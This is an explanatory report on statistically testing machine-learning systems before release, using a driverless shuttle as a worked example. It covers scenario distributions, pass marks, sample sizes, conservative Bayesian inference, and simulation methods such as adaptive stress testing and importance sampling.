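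New software has no usage log. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests that similar products and market research can give a rough usage profile, but that the exact profile is difficult or impossible to know before release. In its worked example with two software modules, a test plan suited to a 50% share for one module left a 3.4% gap in expected reliability when the true share was 62%.

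**Field recordings.** Vehicle recordings can supply details that a trip log lacks. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) tags activities such as braking and changing lanes, searches for combinations of tags that make up a type of scenario, and counts how often each type occurs per hour. According to the paper, these counts are objective only if the recordings come from the conditions in the system's ODD. Recordings from daytime commutes would give a wrong estimate of how often the shuttle meets people leaving bars.

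Rare scenarios are also easy to miss, and it would be a serious mistake to assign one a probability of zero because it never appeared. If 200 hours of recordings contain no child running into the road, the true frequency could still be as high as 1.5 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, with 200 fifteen-minute trips a day, the shuttle would meet such a child about three times every four days.

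**Public statistics.** Official figures cover more people and more years, but they often don't measure the conditions the system will face. Crash records, for example, overrepresent dangerous conditions. If wet nights account for 5% of trips, and people crash three times as often on those trips as on average, wet nights will account for 15% of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes how researchers using police data had to correct for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that a valid comparison of crashes per mile must also account for geography and operating conditions.

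Even Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs has this problem. The ratio of three dogs to four cats is a ratio of animals, not of the pictures the classifier receives. People walk their dogs, so a street camera may well photograph each dog more often than each cat. If it photographs each dog twice as often, dogs make up 60% of the pictures and accuracy falls to 89%, below the 90% the developer promised.

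**Expert estimates.** Musa advises practitioners to look first at earlier releases, business plans and field data, and to estimate only as a last resort. He argues that a profile with errors is still far better than none. That is reasonable for deciding where to spend testing effort, but small errors can change a release decision when the rate is near the limit. If an expert puts wet nights at 5% and dry days at 60% when the true shares are 10% and 55%, the second shuttle's rate appears to be 0.90 but is actually 1.08. Experts may overrate hazards they remember vividly, and a developer's own staff have a reason to underrate difficult conditions. It is safer for the town to have someone independent make the estimates before anyone has seen the test results.

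### Completing a distribution from partial knowledge

Most of these sources give frequencies for one condition at a time. Suppose the town knows that 20% of trips are wet and 25% are at night. The share of trips that are both could be anything from 0% to 20%. If it is x%, the second shuttle has 0.82 + 0.016x serious failures per 10,000 trips, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.14. To narrow that range, the town needs to know how often trips are both wet and at night.

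Engineers often describe such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a graph that stores the probabilities of each condition given the conditions it depends on. For a whole ODD, the probability tables soon become unmanageable. Wiesbrock and Grossmann (2024) outlined an alternative, the *probabilistically extended ontology*, in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*.

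1. Engineers write an ontology of the region and divide each property into classes, such as dry, rain and snow. Each possible combination of classes is a cell.
2. They give each property its own frequencies, ignoring all the others. These are its *marginal* frequencies, which they can often get from a weather service or a railway institute.
3. They state the dependencies, either as a rule (no snow when it is warm) or as an approximate function (temperature rises towards midday).
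4. An algorithm finds a *joint* distribution, with a probability for every combination. It keeps the marginal frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as those frequencies allow.
5. Testers draw combinations at random from the joint distribution and then choose exact values. A speed in the class "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h.

The rule that snow falls only on cold days illustrates the fourth step. If 30% of days are cold and 5% have snow, treating the two as independent would make 3.5% of all days both warm and snowy. The algorithm moves that snow to cold days and moves the same amount of snow-free weather to warm days. All the snow then falls on cold days, while 30% of days are still cold and 5% still have snow.

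For an approximate function, the algorithm solves what mathematicians call an optimal transport problem. It matches times of day to temperatures so that their average distance from the stated curve is as small as the marginal frequencies permit. Because real weather is less orderly than this, Wiesbrock also allows noise. With ordered classes numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the algorithm gives each pairing of class i with class j a starting weight of

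exp(−β(i − j)²),

then rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table until the marginal frequencies are right again. A larger β means a stronger dependency, and a β of zero means none.

For the shuttle, number dry weather and day 0, and wet weather and night 1. Pairing rain with darkness then gives:

| Strength of dependency (β) | Share of wet nights | Second shuttle's serious failures per 10,000 trips |
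|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 11.8% | 1.01 |
| Strongest possible | 20.0% | 1.14 |

Whether the shuttle is acceptable here depends on a setting that an engineer might choose by eye. Wiesbrock notes that engineers can check such settings against data, and the town could count rainy nights in its weather records. The method is most useful where nobody can count every combination, but a wrong dependency is also hardest to notice in those cases.

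The evidence for the method is limited. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough statistical models did significantly better than choosing combinations without regard to frequency. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary railway model to produce test cases for an object detector, but a detailed trial and a comparison with conventional testing are still to come. Wiesbrock's railway demonstration also leaves out dependencies between vehicles, including drivers' habit of slowing down near a crossing, so tests drawn from it would probably contain too many cars approaching the tracks at speed.

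### Testing by frequency or by type

Testers can use the distribution to draw trips in the same proportions as in real use. Many developers of driverless vehicles prefer scenario-based testing, in which they choose types of scenario, often dangerous ones, and test examples of each. Zhao and colleagues showed that neither approach always results in the safer vehicle, and their equations show what determines which one does.

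In their simplest model, one fault causes every failure. A random trip triggers it with probability q, testers run t trips, and developers remove the fault completely if it appears. Trips drawn by frequency miss the fault with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability after testing is

q(1 − q)ᵗ.

Now suppose testers divide the t trips equally among n types, and the fault lies within a single type that makes up a share w of real use. Each test of that type triggers the fault with probability q/w, so the expected failure probability is

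q(1 − q/w)^(t/n).

When these probabilities are small, the second result is lower if w is less than about 1/n. In other words, testing by type works better if the faulty type is rarer in real use than in the tests. For the earlier example of a fault that causes five serious failures per 10,000 shuttle trips, 1,000 test trips give these results:

| Where the fault lies | Share of real trips | Expected failures per 10,000 after testing by frequency | Expected failures per 10,000 after testing four types equally |
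|---|---|---|---|
| Wet nights | 5% | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Wet days | 15% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Dry nights | 20% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Dry days | 60% | 3.0 | 4.1 |

With four types, testing by type does better than the other method only if the fault lies in a type that makes up less than about 25% of trips. If testers divided the region into 100 types, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

Some faults, such as a tendency to overlook pedestrians, can appear in any type of scenario. For these faults, testing by type does better than random sampling only if the chosen tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary trips do. Testers could achieve this by placing many pedestrians beside parked vans, but if they guess wrong about what confuses the system, they could do worse than random sampling.

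These results are about finding faults. To estimate a failure rate from tests chosen by type, testers must weight each type by its real share. The tests within each type must also follow real frequencies, or testers must correct for the difference. The section on simulation covers how to correct for deliberate oversampling. For a gate, it makes sense to search for faults by type first, repair them, and then test the finished version on fresh trips from the scenario distribution.

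### When the weather changes

A correct distribution can become wrong when conditions change. Suppose the town based its shares on records from spring to autumn, and winter brings more rain. The shares are then wrong for winter, even though the second shuttle's software and its failure rate in each condition stay the same.

| Condition | Serious failures per 10,000 trips | Recorded share | Contribution | Winter share | Contribution |
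|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 | 45% | 0.18 |
| Wet day | 2.0 | 15% | 0.30 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Dry night | 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 | 15% | 0.12 |
| Wet night | 4.0 | 5% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.40 |
| All trips | | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 1.30 |

The unchanged shuttle now exceeds the town's limit of 1. Whether it fails depends on the period the limit covers. If a quarter of the year's trips follow the winter pattern, the yearly average is exactly 1.00, which the town would accept. A monthly limit would keep the shuttle off the road in winter. The town therefore has to choose the period, along with the pass mark, before testing.

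The town can also work out how much protection its original gate gives in winter without knowing the failure rate in each condition. The winter pattern doubles the shares of wet days and wet nights and reduces the others. No condition becomes more than twice as common, so the overall failure rate can't more than double. Any shuttle within the limit of 1 serious failure per 10,000 trips on the recorded mix therefore has at most 2 in winter. To keep the rate within 1 in both seasons using one test on the recorded mix, the town can set that test's limit at 0.5. These limits may not hold if winter also changes conditions within a cell, for example by making the rain heavier, or brings conditions the tests left out, such as ice.

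*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to update the risk estimate as frequencies change. In its formula, a cell with share p that has passed t tests contributes p/(t + 2) to the estimated failure probability. If a lightly tested cell becomes more common, the estimate rises, and passing more tests in that cell lowers it again. Detecting such changes after release is part of deciding when to withdraw approval.

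### Reporting a range of distributions

If the town isn't sure how common wet nights are, a single failure rate hides that uncertainty. The town can instead calculate the rate for every distribution it considers plausible and approve the shuttle only if the highest rate is within the limit. If those distributions range from the recorded mix to the winter mix, the second shuttle's rate ranges from 0.90 to 1.30, so the town should reject that shuttle or exclude some wet trips.

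Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models each read the official hazard information for nine chemicals ten times, and a majority vote decided the final answer. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% would concern chemicals with several, and calculated a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% for the combined system. Allowing the share of single-statement chemicals to vary from 5% to 35% widens the range to 2.9% to 6.7%.

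Most of the uncertainty existed before Tunctürk and colleagues varied the mix, so in this example more evidence about the models would help more than better usage data. But nine hand-picked chemicals are a very small sample, and they caution that their ranges are probably too narrow because the calculation treats repeated runs on the same chemical as independent. The range of usage was also only an illustration. A wide range of distributions makes a gate safer but can make it impossible to pass, so the town needs a reason for including each extreme case.

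### How the system changes what it meets

All the data sources discussed so far describe a world without the new system, but other people will react to the shuttle once it is running. Drivers may overtake it more often than a bus if it brakes cautiously, and pedestrians may step out in front of it once they learn that it always stops. A recording of a human driver can't show these reactions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes one way to account for them. When Waymo compares its system with human drivers in simulation, it models what each other road user would have done if its car had been there. The accuracy of the resulting frequencies depends on how well the model predicts people's behaviour.

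The shuttle can also change who travels and when. If a dependable service raises night trips from 25% to 35% of the total, and a fifth of both day and night trips are still wet, the second shuttle's overall rate rises from 0.90 to 0.97 simply because it drives more in the dark. New roads and roadworks alter the distribution too, and Zhao and colleagues list keeping it up to date among their open questions. The town can correct its first estimate during a supervised stage, when the shuttle carries passengers through real traffic with someone ready to take over. Records from this stage include people's reactions to the shuttle, although they may react differently once nobody is behind the wheel.

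## Setting the pass mark and working out how many tests it takes

Once the town has a scenario distribution, it has to decide how often the shuttle may fail and how many test trips would show that the shuttle meets that limit.

### Choosing the pass mark

What counts as a failure largely determines the length of the test, because severe failures are rarer than mild ones. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse than American drivers.

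| Failure counted | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

Counting crashes instead of deaths makes the test about 170 times shorter. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the shuttle's crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes. A shuttle that almost never scrapes a parked car could still fail to detect pedestrians in dark clothing. The town counts any collision that injures someone or could have, which is a compromise between severity and frequency. If the town also wanted to limit deaths to one in 10 million trips, it would need 30 million trips without a death, which would take about 410 years at 200 trips a day.

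The town could then set an absolute limit based on how much harm it would tolerate over the life of the service, as aviation does. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Those aircraft together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one failure in a billion hours. By the same reasoning, the town's limit makes sense only if residents would tolerate about seven serious failures a year.

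A human benchmark is easier to explain to the public, but it has to match the service. If the average shuttle trip is three miles, the American rate of reported injuries is about 0.023 per 10,000 trips, which makes the town's limit look more than 40 times as lenient. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the town also counts collisions that only could have injured someone, and the national figure includes motorways, but it still gives the town good reason to reconsider its limit. Showing that the shuttle matches the national injury rate would take 1.3 million trips without an injury, or nearly 18 years of testing.

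Human performance also changes. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. Matching human performance may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be nowhere near enough, and they think a target of 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible.

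A third option is to require the shuttle to be no more than a stated margin worse than the minibuses it would replace. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the minibuses have exactly one serious failure per 10,000 trips and the shuttle has 0.8. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the town would need about 1.24 million trips for an 80% chance of showing that the shuttle is better. It would need only about 309,000 trips for the same chance of showing that the shuttle is less than 20% worse.

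The margin needs to be set carefully, since five successive replacements, each 20% worse than the last, would leave the town with 2.5 times the original failure rate. The minibuses' own record may also be too short to provide a benchmark. Two serious failures in 20,000 trips are consistent with a true rate from 0.12 to 3.6 per 10,000 trips.

Levy and Perl found no numerical limit in the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU AI Act or the voluntary US framework. Zhao and colleagues list the acceptable failure probability per scenario as an open question. An absolute limit is probably best for the town, with the human and minibus rates published beside it so that residents can judge whether it is strict enough.

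### From the pass mark to a number of trips

Let p be the pass mark and C the required confidence. A shuttle that fails with probability p completes n independent trips without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The town wants such a shuttle to pass no more than 1 − C of the time, so it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.0001 and C = 0.95, n is 29,956. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so at 95% confidence n is close to 3/p. An assessor who wants to limit a system to one failure in its lifetime therefore has to test it for about three lifetimes.

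Raising the confidence level adds fewer trips than making the pass mark stricter. Going from 95% to 99% confidence increases the test to 46,050 trips, while making the pass mark ten times stricter at 95% confidence increases it to about 300,000. Lowering confidence to 50%, a level Kalra and Paddock report the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, would cut the test to 6,932 trips, but a shuttle exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

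If the plan allows up to k failures, the town adds up the probabilities of 0 through k failures for a shuttle exactly at the limit and chooses n so that the total is at most 1 − C. Every plan in this table gives the town the same 95% confidence, but a good shuttle is much more likely to pass the longer ones.

| Failures allowed | Trips needed | Chance of passing at 0.5 serious failures per 10,000 trips | Chance of passing at 0.2 per 10,000 |
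|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 46% | 93% |
| 12 | about 194,400 | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | about 314,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The chance that a good system passes is the *power* of the test. A shuttle with half the permitted failure rate fails the shortest test more than three times in four. To give it a 95% chance of passing, the town needs ten times as many trips, which would take more than four years at 200 a day. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one, for a system expected to have half the permitted rate. With both limits set at 5%, the formula gives almost the same number of trips, about 315,000. The shuttle introduced at the start, with 0.77 serious failures per 10,000 trips, would pass even this test only 38% of the time.

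A test plan that ignores power, the chance of detecting a real difference, can greatly underestimate how much testing is needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference at 95% confidence. Even then, the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting it, and raising that chance to 80% would take more than 11 billion miles.

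The choice of plan depends on how good the developer thinks the shuttle is. If the developer expects it to fail at a fifth of the permitted rate, allowing three failures makes sense, since the shuttle would then have a 93% chance of passing after about 13 months of testing. A developer who expects the failure rate to be only slightly below the limit would do better to improve the shuttle first.

### When the trips are worth less than they seem

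**Small groups.** Only about 1,500 of the 29,956 trips are on wet nights. If none of those ends in a serious failure, the town can rule out only wet-night failure rates above about 20 per 10,000, which is 20 times the overall limit. The original shuttle has eight serious failures per 10,000 wet-night trips, and it would still have a 30% chance of completing all 1,500 without one.

An average miss rate can also hide discrimination. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the detector misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately.

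Separate limits require more testing and make it harder for a good system to pass. A shuttle that fails at half the permitted rate in each of four conditions would pass all four zero-failure tests only about once in 400 attempts. The town could instead set a looser limit for wet nights, such as four failures per 10,000 trips, since they make up only 5% of trips. That would take about 7,500 wet-night trips, or two years at ten a night.

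**Related trips.** Suppose the trips come in daily groups of 20 that share a route, weather and roadworks, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of only 0.05. When one trip ends in a serious failure, each of the other 19 then has about a 5% chance of doing so too, instead of 0.01%. On average, there is almost one other failure in the same group, so the same number of failures falls on roughly half as many days, and a test is more likely to miss them all.

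The usual approximate correction multiplies the number of trips by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation. For groups of 20 this is 1.95, and the test grows from 29,956 trips to about 58,400. If all 200 trips on a given day were related to the same degree, the town would need about 328,000. Testers can avoid some of this cost by spreading trips over more days and routes.

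The correlation between runs is hard to estimate when failures are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed. Before testing, the assessor has to state how likely it is that failures tend to follow one another.

**Repeated attempts.** For a shuttle exactly at the limit, ten attempts without any real improvement raise the chance of a false pass from 5% to 40%. The town can prevent this by making each new attempt harder. It could allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt and halve it on each later attempt, so that the total chance across all attempts never exceeds 5%. The first attempt would then take about 36,900 trips, and each later one about 6,900 more than the one before.

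*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so testing must start again after an update. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried eight models that instead extrapolate a trend of improvement, using data on 528 occasions when Waymo's test cars handed control to a human driver. After correcting the models for past errors, they estimated that the cars would now drive a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles between handovers. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe enough to release, because the latest update could have made the car much worse and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

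**Unplanned looks.** Suppose the shuttle has one serious failure in its 29,956 trips, and the developer proposes to continue to 47,400 trips and apply the plan that allows one failure. Used alone, each plan has a 5% chance of passing a shuttle whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the developer can pass the shuttle under either plan, that chance rises to 7.6%. It rises to about 11% if the developer can also extend the test twice more, to the plans that allow two and three failures.

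A sequential test avoids this problem by fixing the stopping rules in advance, so the town can check the results after every trip. The best-known version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. The town could compare one serious failure per 10,000 trips with half that rate and limit the chance of each kind of error to about 5%. The shuttle would pass after about 58,900 trips without a failure, and each failure would add about 13,900 trips to that target. It would be rejected if it had five failures in the first 10,400 trips or six in the first 24,300, with the limit rising by one failure for about every 13,900 trips after that.

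A shuttle with half the permitted rate would need about 173,000 trips on average to reach a verdict, compared with 314,000 under the fixed plan. A shuttle with a tenth of the permitted rate would usually finish in under 75,000 trips. But the town can't know in advance how long the test will take, and a shuttle whose rate falls between the two rates can take a long time.

### Failures too rare to test for

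Under the rule of three, the number of tests needed is three divided by the pass mark. A town can run 30,000 trips, but stricter pass marks soon require an impossible number. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

In an exchange on a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify putting cars on the road in large numbers. The regulator has to make that decision before a fleet of 100,000 is on the road, so the fleet's record could only show afterwards whether the decision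 was right.

Strigini had made the general argument decades earlier with Bev Littlewood, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered how much a period of safe operation should raise an assessor's confidence in a system. For an airliner that must have less than one accident in a billion hours, they found that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the assessor's existing confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

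Dividing the system into parts doesn't remove the need for a long test. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, and engineers could test each channel separately in a reasonable time. But the channels may share a design mistake or both misread the same unusual situation. To show by testing that they almost never fail together, engineers would have to run them together for about as long as the original test.

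Levy and Perl designed their proposed certificate to cope with such limits. In their example, a regulator adopts aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours for an automatic emergency braking system. Testers take images in which the neural network correctly detects a pedestrian and produce many random variations of each, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each variation, they record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. They fit a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and use it to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest overall. They then average the results over all the images and use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error.

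The proposal's advantages are that testers need no access to the network's internals, another laboratory can repeat the test, and the regulator has to publish the acceptable risk before anyone sees the results. But the test doesn't establish the failure rate the regulator cares about. It starts from images the network classifies correctly, so a network that missed 1% of pedestrians in ordinary images could receive a perfect score. The test also produces a probability per altered image, and Levy and Perl don't give a way to convert between that and the regulator's limit, which is a rate per hour.

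Assuming a normal distribution is another weakness, because the certificate depends on the distribution's extreme tail. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language model scores often don't follow a normal distribution when testers introduce typing errors. In one such experiment, the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value of about 94%. That is a good estimate for a value of that size, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

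Hoeffding's inequality creates the largest obstacle. It limits how far an average of values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. To keep the error below d with confidence C, it requires

n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / (2d²).

For a limit of one in a billion, d can't be larger than one in a billion. At 99% confidence, n is then about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, while the zero-failure rule needs about 4.6 billion tests. A computer that checked a million images a second would finish the 4.6 billion tests in 77 minutes, but would need about 73,000 years for the 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more tests because it doesn't use the fact that outcomes vary very little when failures are extremely rare. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the number of samples in advance and warn that the inequality is very conservative, but they don't calculate the number for their own example,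 and their case study includes no measured result.

A simple count of failures would therefore be a better basis for the certificate. Even so, 4.6 billion images are useful only if they are independent draws from the situations the car will meet. Nobody has that many recordings of pedestrians stepping into the road, and a billion variations of a few thousand images provide far less evidence than a billion separate encounters. Simulation can supply more tests, and importance sampling can reduce the number needed, but both depend on how well the simulator matches real roads.

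### Combining tests with prior knowledge

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing alone can't justify the release of a critical system. They argue that if engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. Assurance for a billion hours would then take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even a limit of one failure in 1,000 uses is hard to verify, because testers have to reproduce the real environment, sample it accurately and recognise every failure. For example, if the shuttle's graders overlooked half of its serious failures, 29,956 apparently perfect trips would support a limit of only two serious failures per 10,000 trips.

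Aviation avoids this problem by examining the design as well. Suppose careful design and checking make engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without a failure then make another 10n hours without one likely. But they don't think engineers can understand a neural network well enough to be that confident in it. Wherever possible, they would guard against its failures with simpler, conventionally engineered protections and base much of their confidence in the overall system on those.

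Conservative Bayesian inference makes this reasoning exact. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates before the test. Few assessors could justify one, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior. The conservative method needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this shuttle has at most one serious failure per million trips". Of all the prior distributions consistent with that belief, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

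Let ε be the ambitious failure rate that the developer aimed for, θ the assessor's prior confidence that the system achieves it, and p the pass mark. Zhao, Robu and colleagues prove that when the test contains no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. The system has rate ε with probability θ, and otherwise it is only just worse than p, which makes it as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n trips without a failure, the probability that it is acceptable is at least

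θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)].

In their main example, a company aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver and wants to show that it is at least as safe as one. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the company's target, it needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The same formula for the shuttle, with a target of one serious failure per million trips and the town's usual limit, gives these results:

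| Prior confidence that the shuttle meets its target | Failure-free trips needed for 95% confidence that it meets the town's limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the town is 95% confident before testing, it needs no trips because that is the confidence it wanted. The method makes conservative assumptions about everything the assessor doesn't specify, but it relies on the stated belief being justified. If the town accepted the developer's claim of 90% without good reason, a shuttle exactly at the limit would have a 47% chance of passing the 7,500-trip test, compared with 5% under the ordinary zero-failure plan.

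So the town needs evidence for the prior that is independent of the test. An emergency braking unit that uses no machine learning might provide it, if engineers had verified the unit by conventional methods and shown that it could prevent serious collisions whatever the main software did. A developer's general reputation would not be enough. Strigini says that even with later refinements of the method, confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand. Zhao and colleagues think no one has yet solved the problem of justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

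The method also reacts strongly to failures. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, a company with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if it began by treating every possible death rate as equally likely. The conservative calculation allows for the possibility that a car meeting the target would be almost perfect, in which case a single death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. No amount of failure-free testing can support a stricter claim than the original target, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

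If the prior is sound, an operator can start with limited use and let operating experience add to the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aircraft system that will run for 100,000 hours across its fleet in the first year. With 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that year's operation, and the first year's record can then justify a second year with more operating hours. They cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who rejects this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. He also notes that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day.

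## Finding and measuring rare failures in simulation

Simulated trips put nobody at risk and cost little, so testers can run far more of them than road trips, and they can decide what happens on each one. This helps with two separate tasks, finding ways the shuttle can fail and estimating how often it would fail in service. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* also distinguishes finding any failure from finding the most likely one. A release gate needs the estimated failure rate, but testers usually search for failures first, because they can measure rare failures efficiently only if they know roughly where to look.

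### Searching for likely failures

Developers can easily make a simulated shuttle crash by having an oncoming car swerve into its lane too late for any driver to avoid it, but they learn little from such a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore search for the most likely failure. They treat everything outside the system's control, such as wind, sensor noise and other people's movements, as a series of disturbances with known probabilities. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, chooses the disturbances.

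1. The algorithm starts a simulated trip and chooses a disturbance at each time step.
2. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more than likely ones. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total shows how likely the whole sequence is.
3. If the trip ends in a failure, the algorithm receives a bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, such as the smallest gap between the shuttle and a pedestrian.
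4. The algorithm stores the sequences it has tried as branches of a tree. On later trips it favours branches that scored well or that it has rarely tried, adds a new branch, and finishes the trip with random disturbances.
5. After many trips, it returns the sequence with the highest total, which engineers can replay.

The search can be run without knowing how the system works inside. Lee and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. They also ran a prototype alongside the older system it was due to replace, and searched for encounters in which only the prototype failed. A shuttle developer could use the same comparison to check whether an update has introduced new failures.

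The search still tends to find unavoidable crashes and to return the same types of crash repeatedly, as Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the reward. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an algorithm rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure.

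Counting the failures from a search doesn't give a failure rate. If 10,000 search runs produce 500 collisions, the shuttle's failure rate isn't 5%, because the algorithm was steering those trips towards collisions and many of them may be near-copies. The probability of the most likely failure isn't the rate either. Suppose the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 others are each half as likely. The overall rate is then about five in 10,000. Failures may still exist even if the search finds none.

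### Importance sampling

To see how testers can measure a rare failure rate, suppose that all of a shuttle's serious failures happen when someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle. This happens on 1% of trips, and the shuttle fails on 1% of those, so its overall rate is one in 10,000. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, give the number of ordinary random draws needed to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε:

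n = (1 − p) / (ε²p).

Estimating the shuttle's failure rate with a 10% error takes about a million simulated trips. About 100 of them would end in failure, and the other 999,900 would add almost no information.

Importance sampling replaces the real distribution p(x) with another distribution, q(x), that produces dangerous trips more often. It then corrects for the change by giving each result a weight:

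estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

As before, f(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose testers draw half their trips only from those on which someone steps out, and the other half from all trips. People then step out on 50.5% of test trips instead of 1%, or 50.5 times too often, so each failure is given a weight of 1/50.5. About 19,700 trips are enough for a 10% error. They produce about 100 failures, which count as roughly two after weighting, for an estimated failure rate of about one in 10,000. Without the weights, the rate would appear about 50 times too high.

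In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) write that the estimate varies least when testers sample only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Doing this exactly would require already knowing every failure, so they approximate it using failures found by adaptive stress testing.

That approximation can leave out a type of failure. Suppose low sun blinds the shuttle's camera on another 1% of trips, and the shuttle fails on 1% of those. Its true failure rate is then two in 10,000, but the testers know only about the failures that involve people stepping out.

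| How testers choose trips | Trips for a 10% error if glare causes no failures | Average estimate with glare failures | Trips for a 10% error with glare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
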